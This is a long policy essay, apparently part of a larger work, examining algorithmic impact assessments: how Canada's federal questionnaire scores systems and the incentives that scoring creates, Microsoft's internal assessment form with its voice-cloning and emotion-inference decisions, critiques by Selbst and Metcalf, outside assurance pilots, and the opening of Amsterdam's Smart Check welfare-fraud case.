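The directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The software doesn't have to be AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a program that sorts applications by complexity using machine-generated criteria needs an assessment. A program that enforces a regulation by rejecting applicants under 18 doesn't need one, because it doesn't replace anyone's judgement.

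Canada's rules cover a system even if a human makes the final decision. The guide's examples include tools that screen résumés and pass the best candidates on to interviews. A Canadian department that bought the rail company's ranking tool would have to assess it, even if a screener reviewed every ranking. A US agency could probably avoid an assessment by following OPM's advice. Canada is also stricter about pilots, because its rules cover a small trial if the output contributes to decisions about real clients.

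But the directive has large gaps. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which deals with nearly every adult in the country, or the Canadian Armed Forces. It also leaves out national security systems, pure research, and systems that a department built or bought before April 2020 and has not significantly modified. The government encourages voluntary compliance in some of these cases.

### What the department has to answer

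There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording of the questions, many of which are about context. The department describes what its clients need and how it identified those needs, names any groups to whom it should not apply the system, and says which clients the system will affect most negatively. It also rates the effects of being wrongly included or overlooked.

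Early in the questionnaire, the department describes the positive effects it expects for clients and Canadian society, and separately the advantages it expects for itself. Separating these may help prevent the drift towards the organisation's own benefits that Blijden and colleagues warned about. The department also describes any trade-offs it considered between clients' interests and the programme's objectives, says whether it looked at alternatives without automation, and explains what would happen if it did not deploy the system. The government added questions about the reasons for automation in April 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

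None of these benefits can lower the score, because answers in the six risk areas can only raise it. If a department expects its software to get disability payments to people three weeks sooner, it writes this in a text box and the level stays the same. This is reasonable, since departments could otherwise escape safeguards by making optimistic forecasts. But it means the "impact level" measures only a system's danger, so staff who care mainly about the level have little reason to think hard about whom else the system could help.

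Two questions concern ecosystems. One covers the effects of developing, running and maintaining the system, which would include its electricity use. The other covers the effects of the system's decisions, which matter much more for some departments. For example, a model that helps to issue commercial fishing licences might run on a single laptop and still contribute to the collapse of a fish stock. A team could complete NIST's entry on the environmental impact of AI models without considering effects of this second kind.

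### Working out the level

The department's score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a system gets 90 of the 169 possible points for risk. That is 53%, so it starts at Level III. If it also gets at least 80% of the possible mitigation points, which means 62 of 77, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. The score then drops from 90 to 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum, and the system moves down to Level II.

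The table lists some of the main duties at each level, from the April 2023 text of the directive. The deputy head is a department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other identity factors | None | Required | Required | Required |
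| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A human decides | A human decides |
| Explanation | General one, published | Individual one for anyone refused | Individual one for anyone refused | Individual one for anyone refused |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. The draft it had circulated, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed requiring the senior official in charge of the programme to approve systems at Levels I and II, and keeping the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

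The deduction therefore makes a large difference for the 90-point system. At Level III a human has to make each final decision and the deputy head has to approve the system, while at Level II the software can refuse a claim by itself.

The 15% deduction is also all or nothing, and a department needs 62 mitigation points to get it. For systems that score between about 86 and 99 for risk, one mitigation point can determine whether a human has to be involved. A team with 61 points has a strong incentive to add a safeguard, but once it reaches 62, further safeguards don't improve its score, however useful they might be. The mitigation questions in the first round cover what the department will do, so the early score partly reflects its intentions. The second round covers what it has done.

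Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could get the other 67, and the full 15% deduction, without consulting anybody. The directive separately requires it to consult its lawyers, and it would have to explain in the published form why it had not consulted the clients most affected, which might be embarrassing. Those clients are probably the people most likely to tell it about effects it had not expected.

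Even a system that scored all 169 points could go ahead if the Treasury Board approved it.

### When nobody knows the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a team that doesn't know whether it has a safeguard gets no credit for it. But on risk questions, it leads teams to score an unknown danger as a small one.

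The 90-point system can also reach Level II without the deduction. If the team can't answer two questions that would have added three points each, and selects the lowest option for both, the score falls to 84, which is 49.7% of 169. That puts the system at Level II, the same level it reached with 62 points of mitigation.

This seems backwards for a tool meant to make people think about effects they don't expect. A team that spends a month finding out how its system affects people's health may get a higher score and more duties than a team that never looked. NIST suggests that organisations consider not going ahead when the risks are too hard to map, whereas Canada's rule lets a department count unknown risks in the system's favour.

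The rule has some merit, but the reasons for it don't require giving unknowns the lowest score. Teams know little at the start of a project, so if every unknown got the maximum score, nearly every project would start at Level III or IV, and staff would quickly learn to guess instead of admitting that they didn't know. By the second round, many of the unknowns should be resolved, and the score could rise accordingly. The secretariat could instead have used a middle value or allowed unknowns in the first round only.

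The 2025 wording reduces the problem in places. For example, when asked whether biases in the training data could lead to discrimination, a team can answer "unsure" and must then explain why, so anyone who reads the published form can see what the team doesn't know. But when a team must choose between four sizes of impact and picks "little to no impact" because it has no idea, its choice looks the same as a confident one. The team must also describe how it chose, and a careful reader might notice that the description lacks detail.

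Outside experts provide another check. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to first compare the answers with the available evidence and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department then writes a response to the review, and the official responsible for the programme considers both before launch. The department can reject a recommendation but should give its reasons.

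A good reviewer would probably catch a missing answer about health. But expert review starts at Level II, so a system placed at Level I because its team didn't know enough won't be reviewed. The rule about unknown answers is therefore most harmful for systems that nobody outside the department has to check.

### More points for data than for impact

Data questions are worth up to 55 points in total and impact questions up to 52. There are fewer data questions, so each is worth 3.4 points on average, compared with 2.6 for an impact question.

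| Invented system | Points | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum on impact, nothing elsewhere | 52 | 31% | II |
| Maximum everywhere except impact | 117 | 69% | III |
| Maximum everywhere except data | 114 | 67% | III |

Real systems won't look like this, because software that can ruin people's lives usually handles personal information too. Still, the first row shows that the worst possible answers about rights, health, money and reversibility don't get a system past "moderate impact" on their own. The last row shows that no system can reach Level IV unless its data also look risky.

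Several of the data questions deal with possible harm, such as whether the training data represent the people the department serves. In others, which are closer to an IT inventory, the department states the security classification of its data and whether the system connects to other IT systems or takes input from a network-connected device. These questions matter for privacy and security, but they would rarely lead anyone to discover that rejected applicants are giving up on a benefit.

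A team that wants a lower level may also find it more effective to change the data than to change what happens to people. For example, it could drop a data source, which might protect clients' privacy or make the system less accurate for people whose circumstances only that source recorded.

The best defence of the weighting is that people can check facts about data, such as whether a system uses personal information. Whether the system's effect on someone's economic interests is "moderate" or "high" is a matter of opinion, and even the experienced raters in the Farsight study barely agreed on severity. Two teams assessing the same system would probably agree more about its data than about its impact, so a score that depends heavily on data should be more consistent. It's less clear that such a score measures the danger to people.

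### Work permits and passports

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has been the heaviest user of the questionnaire. In August 2024, nearly half of the published assessments were for its systems, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024).

IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) covers a project called "Automated Triage and Positive Eligibility Determinations of In-Canada Work Permit Applications". The applicants are people already in Canada, including foreign students who have just graduated there. The system sorts applications and can find applicants eligible, but the title doesn't mention finding anyone ineligible. If the system works as its title suggests, software should not refuse anyone a permit. This restriction is sensible, although IRCC may well have chosen it before anyone opened the questionnaire.

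The form also records the system's context. The system belongs to the temporary workers programme, the branch responsible for it handles operations planning and performance, and the project is at the implementation stage. The description begins with the department's aim, which is to streamline assessments so that IRCC's decision-makers can process applications more efficiently. Applicants would presumably benefit from faster answers too.

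The respondent's name field contains "Various Stakeholders at IRCC", and the job title field contains "N/A". Readers can't easily judge an answer about applicants' lives without knowing whether an immigration officer or a programmer wrote it. Kaye reports that IT staff often completed the early assessments, and they would have known far more about the data than about the applicants. Since 2025 the form has included fields for the name of the senior official responsible for the programme and for the teams consulted.

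A system that can only approve applications can still have bad effects that are easy to miss. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a department where each applicant used to wait 12 weeks (the figures are invented). The software clears 6,000 of them in a week. The other 4,000 go to officers and still wait 12 weeks, because the department has moved some of its officers elsewhere. The average wait falls from 12 weeks to 5.4, so the department can truthfully report a large improvement.

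The 4,000 might include graduates who changed colleges halfway through, or whose names are spelled differently on two documents. None of them is worse off yet, but officers may become more suspicious of these applications if they start to assume that the software clears all the good ones. Employers may also get used to getting an answer in one week and withdraw job offers from people who are still waiting after two months.

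The 2025 questionnaire would reveal some of this. The department has to describe which groups will suffer most and how serious it is for the system to overlook someone. It also has to answer a question about training staff on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Another question is whether people could suffer from *not* being subject to the tool, but it appears only if the department applies the tool to some of its clients and not others. In the example, all 10,000 applications go through the software, so the team would answer "100%" and never see that question, although the 4,000 are in much the same position as people left out.

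In October 2022 IRCC (2022) published results for a system that helps to process passport applications. It also completed a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people of different genders, ages, ethnicities and so on. According to the public record, this analysis covers how to mitigate any unintended outcomes, particularly from the way the system triages applicants. The material most relevant to NIST's claim is therefore in an accompanying document rather than in the score. Under the 2023 directive, Level I systems do not need this analysis either.

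### How many systems have been assessed

In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems across federal institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 departments and agencies.

The number of published assessments is much smaller. IRCC told a parliamentary committee in *CIMM* (2023) that it had published seven by December 2023. If it had seven to nine by the following August and that was nearly half of the total, there were probably 15 to 20 altogether. Departments have published more since. The Open Government Portal, where the results appear, lists one for facial recognition in the passport programme from August 2025 and one for study permit extensions from that November. But even if the total had doubled to 40 by the time the register came out, it would have been less than a tenth of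 409.

Many entries in the register need no assessment, because the system doesn't affect anyone's rights or interests, is still in development, or predates April 2020. For example, a tool that summarises news articles for staff is AI, but it makes no decisions about people. So nine in ten systems aren't necessarily breaking the rules. A simple rules-based program can also need an assessment without being AI, and IRCC's list for the committee had a column for whether each system used AI.

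Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, which leaves about 57 that are not. Those 57 are not the right number to compare the assessments with either, because internal systems can also affect the public. Only staff use an immigration officer's triage tool, but it affects thousands of people outside the government. The applicants are indirect stakeholders, so a count based on users leaves them out.

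To calculate a real compliance rate, someone would have to go through the register and decide which systems the directive covers. The government could make this easy by adding a field to each entry for whether the directive applies and another for a link to the assessment. The fields that Das and colleagues describe include the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results. The government calls the register an early version, which it assembled from existing sources (including the published assessments) to get feedback, so later versions may be more useful.

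Das and colleagues argue more broadly that the register presents AI as reliable tooling and leaves out the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to operate it. A reader can learn that a system exists but not how to contest what it does. The assessments are better in this respect because the 2025 form includes the recourse process, the system's role in the decision and the effects on clients, but unfortunately few have been published.

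### Whether the score measures harm

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, raise a deeper objection. They warn that algorithmic impacts may become measures that suit the organisation but are too far from what people experience. After looking at the history of impact assessment in other fields, they distinguish impacts from harms. A harm is what happens to a person, while an impact is a construct that people agree on so that an organisation can assess the harm and somebody can hold it responsible.

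The Montreal AI Ethics Institute illustrates this with face recognition. A company might require that its model's accuracy differ by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. The company can measure this impact and meet the target, but the target doesn't cover how it feels for a woman to be misrecognised repeatedly, or how much money she loses as a result.

The same thing could happen with work permits. Suppose a graduate waits 12 weeks for a permit and her employer gives the job to someone else. The department might rate the effects of its decision as brief and reversible because it eventually granted the permit, even though she lost the job. Each answer on the form could be reasonable, and the total score could still be a poor measure of how the decision affected her.

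Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to define impacts as close as possible to the actual harms, with help from affected communities and various experts. In Canada's tool, the department chooses the answers and the secretariat sets the weights. The department can consult clients, which is worth at most 10 points, but clients don't decide what counts as a "high" impact on their own lives.

One argument for scoring is that it makes duties enforceable. If a department's Level III system refuses claims by itself, a journalist or a claimant's lawyer can look up the level, read the directive and show that the department has broken a rule. Under the Dutch assessment, the lawyer would have to argue that the team had weighed the interests badly, and the team could reply that it had weighed them carefully. A score can also change a design when nobody has noticed anything new. A department whose system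 reaches 51% has to have a human make the final decision, even if its staff see no reason to.

This advantage depends on the score being right and on somebody enforcing the rule. The department calculates its own score. The World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores from tools like this can create further risks through errors or misinterpretation, especially with little guidance on how to use them. The April 2023 text of the directive let the Treasury Board respond to breaches with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. The Government of Canada left that section out of its 2024 draft and proposed that the secretariat monitor departments and publish an annual summary. Publicity might work better than a penalty that nobody uses, but it would depend on people reading the summary.

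The two sides can both be right, because the score has two uses. It is a decent way to decide which systems need an expert review or a human decision, even though it doesn't measure exactly how dangerous each system is. But a manager who reads "Level II" as proof that the harm is moderate has misunderstood the score, because it is a bad way to find out what a system does to people.

Another proposal in the 2024 draft would require departments to document clients' complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrode the system, and to use these records to identify and correct problems. If the graduate who lost her job complained, the department would have to record it, but her case wouldn't change the system's level until the department completed a new assessment.

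## Microsoft's impact assessment and its effect on products

Canadian departments must publish their answers, but private companies don't have to, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a review changed a product. In June 2022, Microsoft released the blank form that its product teams fill in, the *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (Microsoft, 2022). The accompanying guide (Microsoft, 2022) includes a worked example about hospital beds. Microsoft has also publicly explained several product decisions.

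The form is part of the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI. Under the Standard, teams must complete the assessment early, typically when they define what the product is for, and get all necessary approvals before development starts. They must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage.

### One intended use at a time

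A team starts by listing everything somebody might do with the system, however outlandish. It then sorts the list into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuse. The team designs and tests for intended uses. Unsupported uses are foreseeable but untested or inadvisable, and misuse can be deliberate or accidental. In the hospital example, staff allocate beds using predictions of how long patients will stay. An insurer that refused to pay for stays longer than predicted would be using the system in an unsupported way.

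For each intended use, the team specifies who uses the system, for what purpose and where, and then answers the main questions again. A face recogniser that opens office doors and also greets guests in a hotel lobby needs two sets of answers. It is difficult to complete the form without some thought about context, although Microsoft accepts a description of the setting as brief as "at work".

The team also explains how people solve the problem today, why the system would be better and what evidence would show it. Microsoft calls this fitness for purpose. The team then lists stakeholders in a table, with benefits and harms for each. The guide has ten prompts for finding stakeholders, from end users to passers-by and hackers. Microsoft's definition of direct stakeholders includes anyone the system evaluates, so it would cover the rail company's applicants even though they never use the ranking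 tool.

Suppose a team is building a tool that listens to doctors' appointments and drafts the medical notes. Part of its table might look like this (the product and answers are invented).

| Stakeholder | Potential benefit | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Finishes the day's notes before going home | Stops checking the drafts after a few good weeks |
| Patient | The doctor looks at them instead of the keyboard | The note leaves out an allergy to penicillin |
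| Daughter who interprets for her mother | Gets a written summary to check her understanding | The tool records her own remarks as her mother's symptoms |
| Medical secretary | Types less | Loses some of her paid hours |

Later in the form, the team describes the tool's limitations and predictable failures, and states whether failures are more likely or more serious for marginalised groups. Suppose the team tests the tool on 1,000 appointments. Serious errors appear in 2% of the notes for 900 patients with common accents and in 6% of the notes for the other 100. The overall rate is 24 notes in 1,000, or 2.4%, which might look good enough to launch. Answering the question about groups should lead the team to find the 6% rate, provided it has recorded enough people with other accents to detect it.

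To help teams think of failures and misuse, Microsoft suggests that they take a hacker's perspective, consider what a non-expert might assume, and imagine a very negative news story about the system. The team then gathers all the harms in a final table, with an initial idea for reducing each one. For the missing allergy, the tool could make the doctor confirm the patient's allergies separately before it saves a note.

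The guide gives teams much less help with identifying benefits than harms. It has one general question about how a stakeholder might benefit, and 13 sets of questions about harms, plus references to separate privacy, security and accessibility standards. Microsoft says this is because teams often find it difficult to think of negative effects. The workshop teams in the study by Govers and colleagues had the opposite problem, but they were not assessing their own product. People who have spent months on a product may well need more help with harms.

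The imbalance is harder to defend in the final summary, which has no space for benefits. Reviewers who skipped to the summary would read about the missing allergy but not about the doctor's free evening.

### Extra review for sensitive uses

A use is "sensitive" if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The note-taking tool meets at least the first two conditions, because life opportunities include healthcare and leaving an allergy out of a patient's notes can kill the patient. Teams must report such uses to Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI.

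Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes three stages of review: identification, assessment and mitigation. First, an employee submits the case, such as a salesperson whose customer wants something unusual. A "Responsible AI Champ", trained as a link between ordinary staff and the central teams, then gathers the facts and looks for guidance from similar cases. If they find none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to the Sensitive Uses Working Group, part of the company's Aether committee on AI ethics.

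The minimum requirements are much lower for an ordinary use. The team's PM (usually a product or program manager) should verify that the form is complete, and a reviewer confirms that people with different expertise worked on it. Microsoft's examples are engineers, designers and data scientists, who may all work in the same office. The guide lists focus groups and conversations with stakeholders as acceptable evidence of fitness for purpose, but a team can choose other evidence. A developer could therefore complete the form without speaking to a patient, and the company would have no central check if the team also failed to recognise the use as sensitive.

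### A voice tool that waited two years

Custom Neural Voice, which can imitate a person's voice from a short sample, provides the clearest evidence that a Microsoft review changed a product. The tool could restore a voice to people who have lost their speech, but it could also help someone fake a politician's voice. Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) reports that the Sensitive Uses panel debated the tool for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, before approving its full release in February 2021.

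The panel's conditions require Microsoft to verify the speaker's consent and a team that includes Responsible AI Champs to approve purchases. In *Microsoft's Framework for Building AI Systems Responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) attributes the restrictions to its responsible AI programme, including the Sensitive Uses review. It adds that technical controls help ensure the speaker takes part in creating the synthetic voice.

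This covers three of the four steps. Someone asked about misuse, the panel took the answer seriously, and Microsoft delayed and restricted the product. Impersonation is an obvious danger of a voice imitator, so the panel may not have noticed much new. It probably contributed by working out which controls would preserve the benefit. Both accounts come from Microsoft, one through an interview with its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton. The delay could also have harmed people who were losing their voices in 2019 and wanted to record them before the panel had finished.

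Microsoft introduced the first version of its Standard internally in the autumn of 2019, but it missed a different problem with speech, which outside researchers exposed. In March 2020, their academic study found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft concluded that its testing before release had not covered the diversity of people's speech well enough, and it hired a sociolinguist and began to collect more varied recordings.

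### Why Microsoft stopped selling emotion inference

Azure Face is a Microsoft service that analyzes pictures of faces sent by other companies' programs. Until June 2022, the analysis could include the person's supposed emotional state, gender and age, and whether they had a smile, a beard or makeup. On June 21, 2022, Microsoft closed these features to new customers and gave existing ones until June 30, 2023, to stop using them, according to its announcement on the Azure site. Microsoft also began to require approval for facial recognition, which identifies people, but left basic face detection open to everyone.

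Microsoft said it dropped emotion inference because experts do not agree on what emotions are, the link between expressions and feelings does not hold across uses, regions and groups of people, and the technology raises privacy concerns. If an employer used it to score video interviews, for example, it might label an applicant who frowns when concentrating as angry. These scientific doubts don't apply to visible attributes such as beards, but Microsoft worried that customers could use any of the attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

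These reasons closely match two parts of the assessment form, fitness for purpose and misuse. In the guide, published the same month, Microsoft gives smiling as an example of a bad measure of emotion, because emotion is an internal state and smiling is not. These similarities don't show that the form led to the decision.

Microsoft described the withdrawal as part of bringing Azure Face into line with the Standard. But it also wrote that cases like this one had informed the Standard, and that the fitness requirement "now" helps it assess whether a system is valid at the outset. The question about fitness may therefore have resulted from the trouble with Azure Face as much as it led to the withdrawal. Microsoft credited the Sensitive Uses review with the limits on synthetic voices, but not with this decision.

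Hill (2022) wrote in the New York Times article *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* that activists and academics had for years called face analysis software biased, unreliable or invasive, and that Microsoft was acknowledging some of their criticisms. Google had been blocking new emotion features since early 2020, Reuters reported. Microsoft began reviewing its own tool's accuracy in 2021, according to Tech Monitor, which also mentions the threat of stricter regulation. Earlier in 2022, the privacy group Fight for the Future had campaigned against emotion AI at Zoom, and Amazon and Meta had already scaled back their use of facial recognition, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported.

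Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, offered a commercial explanation. She told VentureBeat she believed Microsoft was giving up these features simply because it might have no control over how customers used them. Her explanation is hard to separate from the official reasons, since a company that can't control misuse has both an ethical and a legal problem.

Outsiders most likely raised the main objection, and internal work turned it into a decision with a date and a scope. Microsoft says it worked with researchers inside and outside the company on the technology's limitations, possible benefits and trade-offs. A dated assessment of Azure Face could show whether staff had raised the problem before the critics did. As it stands, the case is decent evidence that a company with a review process can change its mind, but weak evidence that the process helped it foresee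 any problems, because the features were already on sale.

Microsoft also considered the features' benefits and kept them for controlled accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people. A smile is no better a guide to emotion in that app than elsewhere, but a blind woman who hears that her friend looks happy can ask the friend, while a job applicant may never learn that a computer scored their face. Microsoft treated the same inference differently because of its context, which is close to what NIST has in mind.

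The withdrawal was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* advised people to read the wording carefully, since Microsoft had ruled out only "open-ended API access", a general connection that any customer's software could use. Whether people were better off depends on what customers did next, because an employer that wanted to score applicants' faces could have looked for another supplier.

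### Reviews of generative AI

Microsoft now also has to review systems that have no single purpose. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes reviews before deployment and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft's oversight included every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release of its own Phi models. A Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team advises on higher-risk uses, notably of generative AI in healthcare and science. Microsoft has also built an internal workflow tool that brings together the Standard's requirements.

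A team that approved everything could report the same complete coverage. To test NIST's claim, it would be more useful to know how many products Microsoft delayed, restricted or refused after a review, and how many of those decisions depended on something the product team had not already noticed.

Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, a newer form for engineers, may connect the questions to the product more directly because it is meant to produce items for a project's backlog, the list of tasks that developers still have to do. It also checks projects against Microsoft's Standard and NIST's framework. If the accent problem in the note-taking tool becomes a task assigned to someone, that person has to fix, postpone or delete it, and there is a record of what they did. Microsoft warns on the form that the assessment can't certify that a system is completely safe or fair.

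### The people who fill in the forms

In the guide, Microsoft tells teams to schedule at least one session for each of four group activities: identifying uses, finding stakeholders, listing benefits and harms, and planning mitigations. These sessions take a modest amount of time for a large product, and people have to fit them around their other work. The data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed mostly ignored the templates, training and coaches available to them.

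Product teams can also lose the specialists who help them. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its central ethics and society team, which was separate from the Office of Responsible AI, the group that sets the rules. A former employee said the team had helped product teams understand how to apply Microsoft's principles, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft told the newsletter Platformer that its product teams now had people accountable for putting those principles into practice. People on product teams have the advantage of knowing the product and attending the meetings where decisions are made, but they also have launch dates to meet.

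In a study at another large technology company, *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues developed a template with 14 AI practitioners (mostly researchers) and six compliance experts. They gave benefits their own section and tried to emphasise them as much as risks, unlike the existing templates they compared, including Microsoft's. The practitioners understood why they should consider organisations and society, but found it hard to define effects on anyone beyond direct users.

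Another 13 people then read a completed report about an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings. They gave the template average scores between 3.87 and 4.12 out of 5 on the study's four design requirements. They wanted to use the template while designing a product, as well as for compliance before launch. One compliance expert suggested redoing the assessment whenever the social setting changes, and mentioned a national system for predicting people's job prospects that became unusable during the Covid-19 pandemic.

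These are opinions about a document, and nobody observed a team using it to design anything. The raters may also have been kinder than strangers would be. The paper describes its eight practitioners as new participants, but their listed ages, specialisms and years of experience almost exactly match those of eight people who helped design the template.

Six respondents wanted software to fill in the report automatically, but an automatic answer may defeat the purpose if the designer doesn't stop to think about it. Bogucka and colleagues also warn that people may be afraid to report negative effects, which makes problems look smaller than they are.

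### Selbst's objection

Selbst made a more general version of that warning in 2021. Only a firm's own staff know enough about a system to assess it, so even a legally required assessment depends on the firm's cooperation. The firm also bears the cost of the work and of any changes it leads to. Selbst expected firms to interpret the task in terms of their existing priorities, such as profit and avoiding liability. Firms could then end up completing forms that demonstrate compliance but change very little.

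This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose the team behind the note-taking tool writes that serious errors are three times as frequent for patients with less common accents. A company lawyer points out that an injured patient's solicitor would want to read this aloud in court. The team changes it to "accuracy may vary between speakers", which is true but would not make any manager delay a launch.

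One reply is that early assessment makes it easier for teams to be honest. Before development starts, a team can add recordings of more accents to its plan without admitting that anything is wrong. Microsoft's Standard does well to call for early assessment. But it cannot help with products that are already on sale, and a team that has built nothing yet has no error rates to report.

Documentation is another possible answer, but it helps outsiders only if they can access it. New Zealand's government chatbot project, GovGPT, used Microsoft's template, and its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* is on a public website for official information requests. Microsoft's own teams have no general duty to publish their assessments. Keeping the assessments private may make the teams more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them.

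Senior people can make a firm act on a finding even when doing so loses it money. Reuters describes how, in 2020, a Google Cloud committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers considered a financial firm's request for AI to assess borrowers. Google expected the market for AI credit scoring to be worth billions of dollars a year. The committee still voted unanimously against the project, because the system would learn from past lending and could repeat the discrimination in it. It also ruled out all similar deals until Google could resolve the problem.

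Early in the pandemic, an IBM board of about 20 department leaders declined a client's request for face recognition that would detect fevers and face coverings. The board decided that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy. These examples, like the voice tool, show that internal reviewers sometimes do more than approve paperwork, though they are also the examples that companies chose to tell a journalist. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent company committees might be better than any other solution, but he did not think they were realistic.

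### Testing outside review

If insiders have reasons to overlook problems, a firm could have outsiders do the assessment. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed and tried out a method for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "assurance" to mean examining both a system and how an organisation built it. This can take place throughout development and ends with advice on improvements.

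The reviewers interview leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people, and collect data, code and documents. They grade each part of the work on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. For example, the process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if the old way was better in every relevant organisational respect.

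Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first was a tool that labels business documents at a private firm, where they interviewed four employees. They found that the firm had built it partly because leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. The tool's intended users had too little say at the start, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Asking who needed the tool before writing any code might have saved the firm a lot of work.

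The second system helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and the researchers interviewed seven people involved with it. One user wanted to know how the model would affect people later but had no way to find out. Three teams had worked on the system by then, and people struggled to remember early decisions. This supports the case for early review and written records, since an outsider who reviews a system late may find nobody who can explain why it exists.

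These pilots show that outsiders can find serious problems, but not that outside review improves systems. The firm had already retired the document tool. The housing system was still in testing, and the study did not track whether the agency changed anything. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and say that a proper test would take years and randomly choose which systems get the new method.

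The pilots also illustrate Selbst's point about information. The researchers did not obtain the systems' data, performance figures or documentation, so they relied on what people told them. They interviewed no one who needed housing, and one user of the system doubted that such people would understand the questions. The work also has a potential conflict of interest, because the research centre that funded it is sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that would be well placed to sell this kind of assurance. NIST also funded the work.

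Six experts in AI auditing and governance generally thought the method was sound and usable, but one, a lawyer at a large car company, couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. Internal reviewers know the business better, outside reviewers cost money, and a bad grade is embarrassing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting reviews at the decision about what to build, when they cost least, and studying whether publishing the reports regularly would put pressure on firms.

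Critics can also examine a product without an invitation if it is on the market, as the speech researchers did in 2020. Microsoft's approval process for facial recognition keeps out some customers who would misuse the service, but it could also hinder testing by independent researchers.

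## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam gave outsiders access that companies rarely allow. Between 2019 and 2023, the city developed, tested on real applicants and then dropped Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch), an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, asked the city for documents, code and data. It had fought for months or years to get such material elsewhere, but Amsterdam handed it over immediately. Officials were confident at the time that they had designed a fair system, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

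Lighthouse Reports worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and gave the journalists the totals. Their account of the project is in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the statistics are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

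*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system, notes that there are comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems governments use. In the Amsterdam case, the journalists had to trust the city to run their tests honestly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the totals largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports, and officials faking the numbers would presumably have chosen more flattering ones.

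### What the city wanted to fix

Dutch authorities had a poor record with such systems. The national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles for childcare benefit fraud, and over six years wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court held that the law behind SyRI did not fairly balance fraud detection against privacy. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

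Smart Check was meant to take over the initial review of welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. An investigation may also delay money the applicant needs. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

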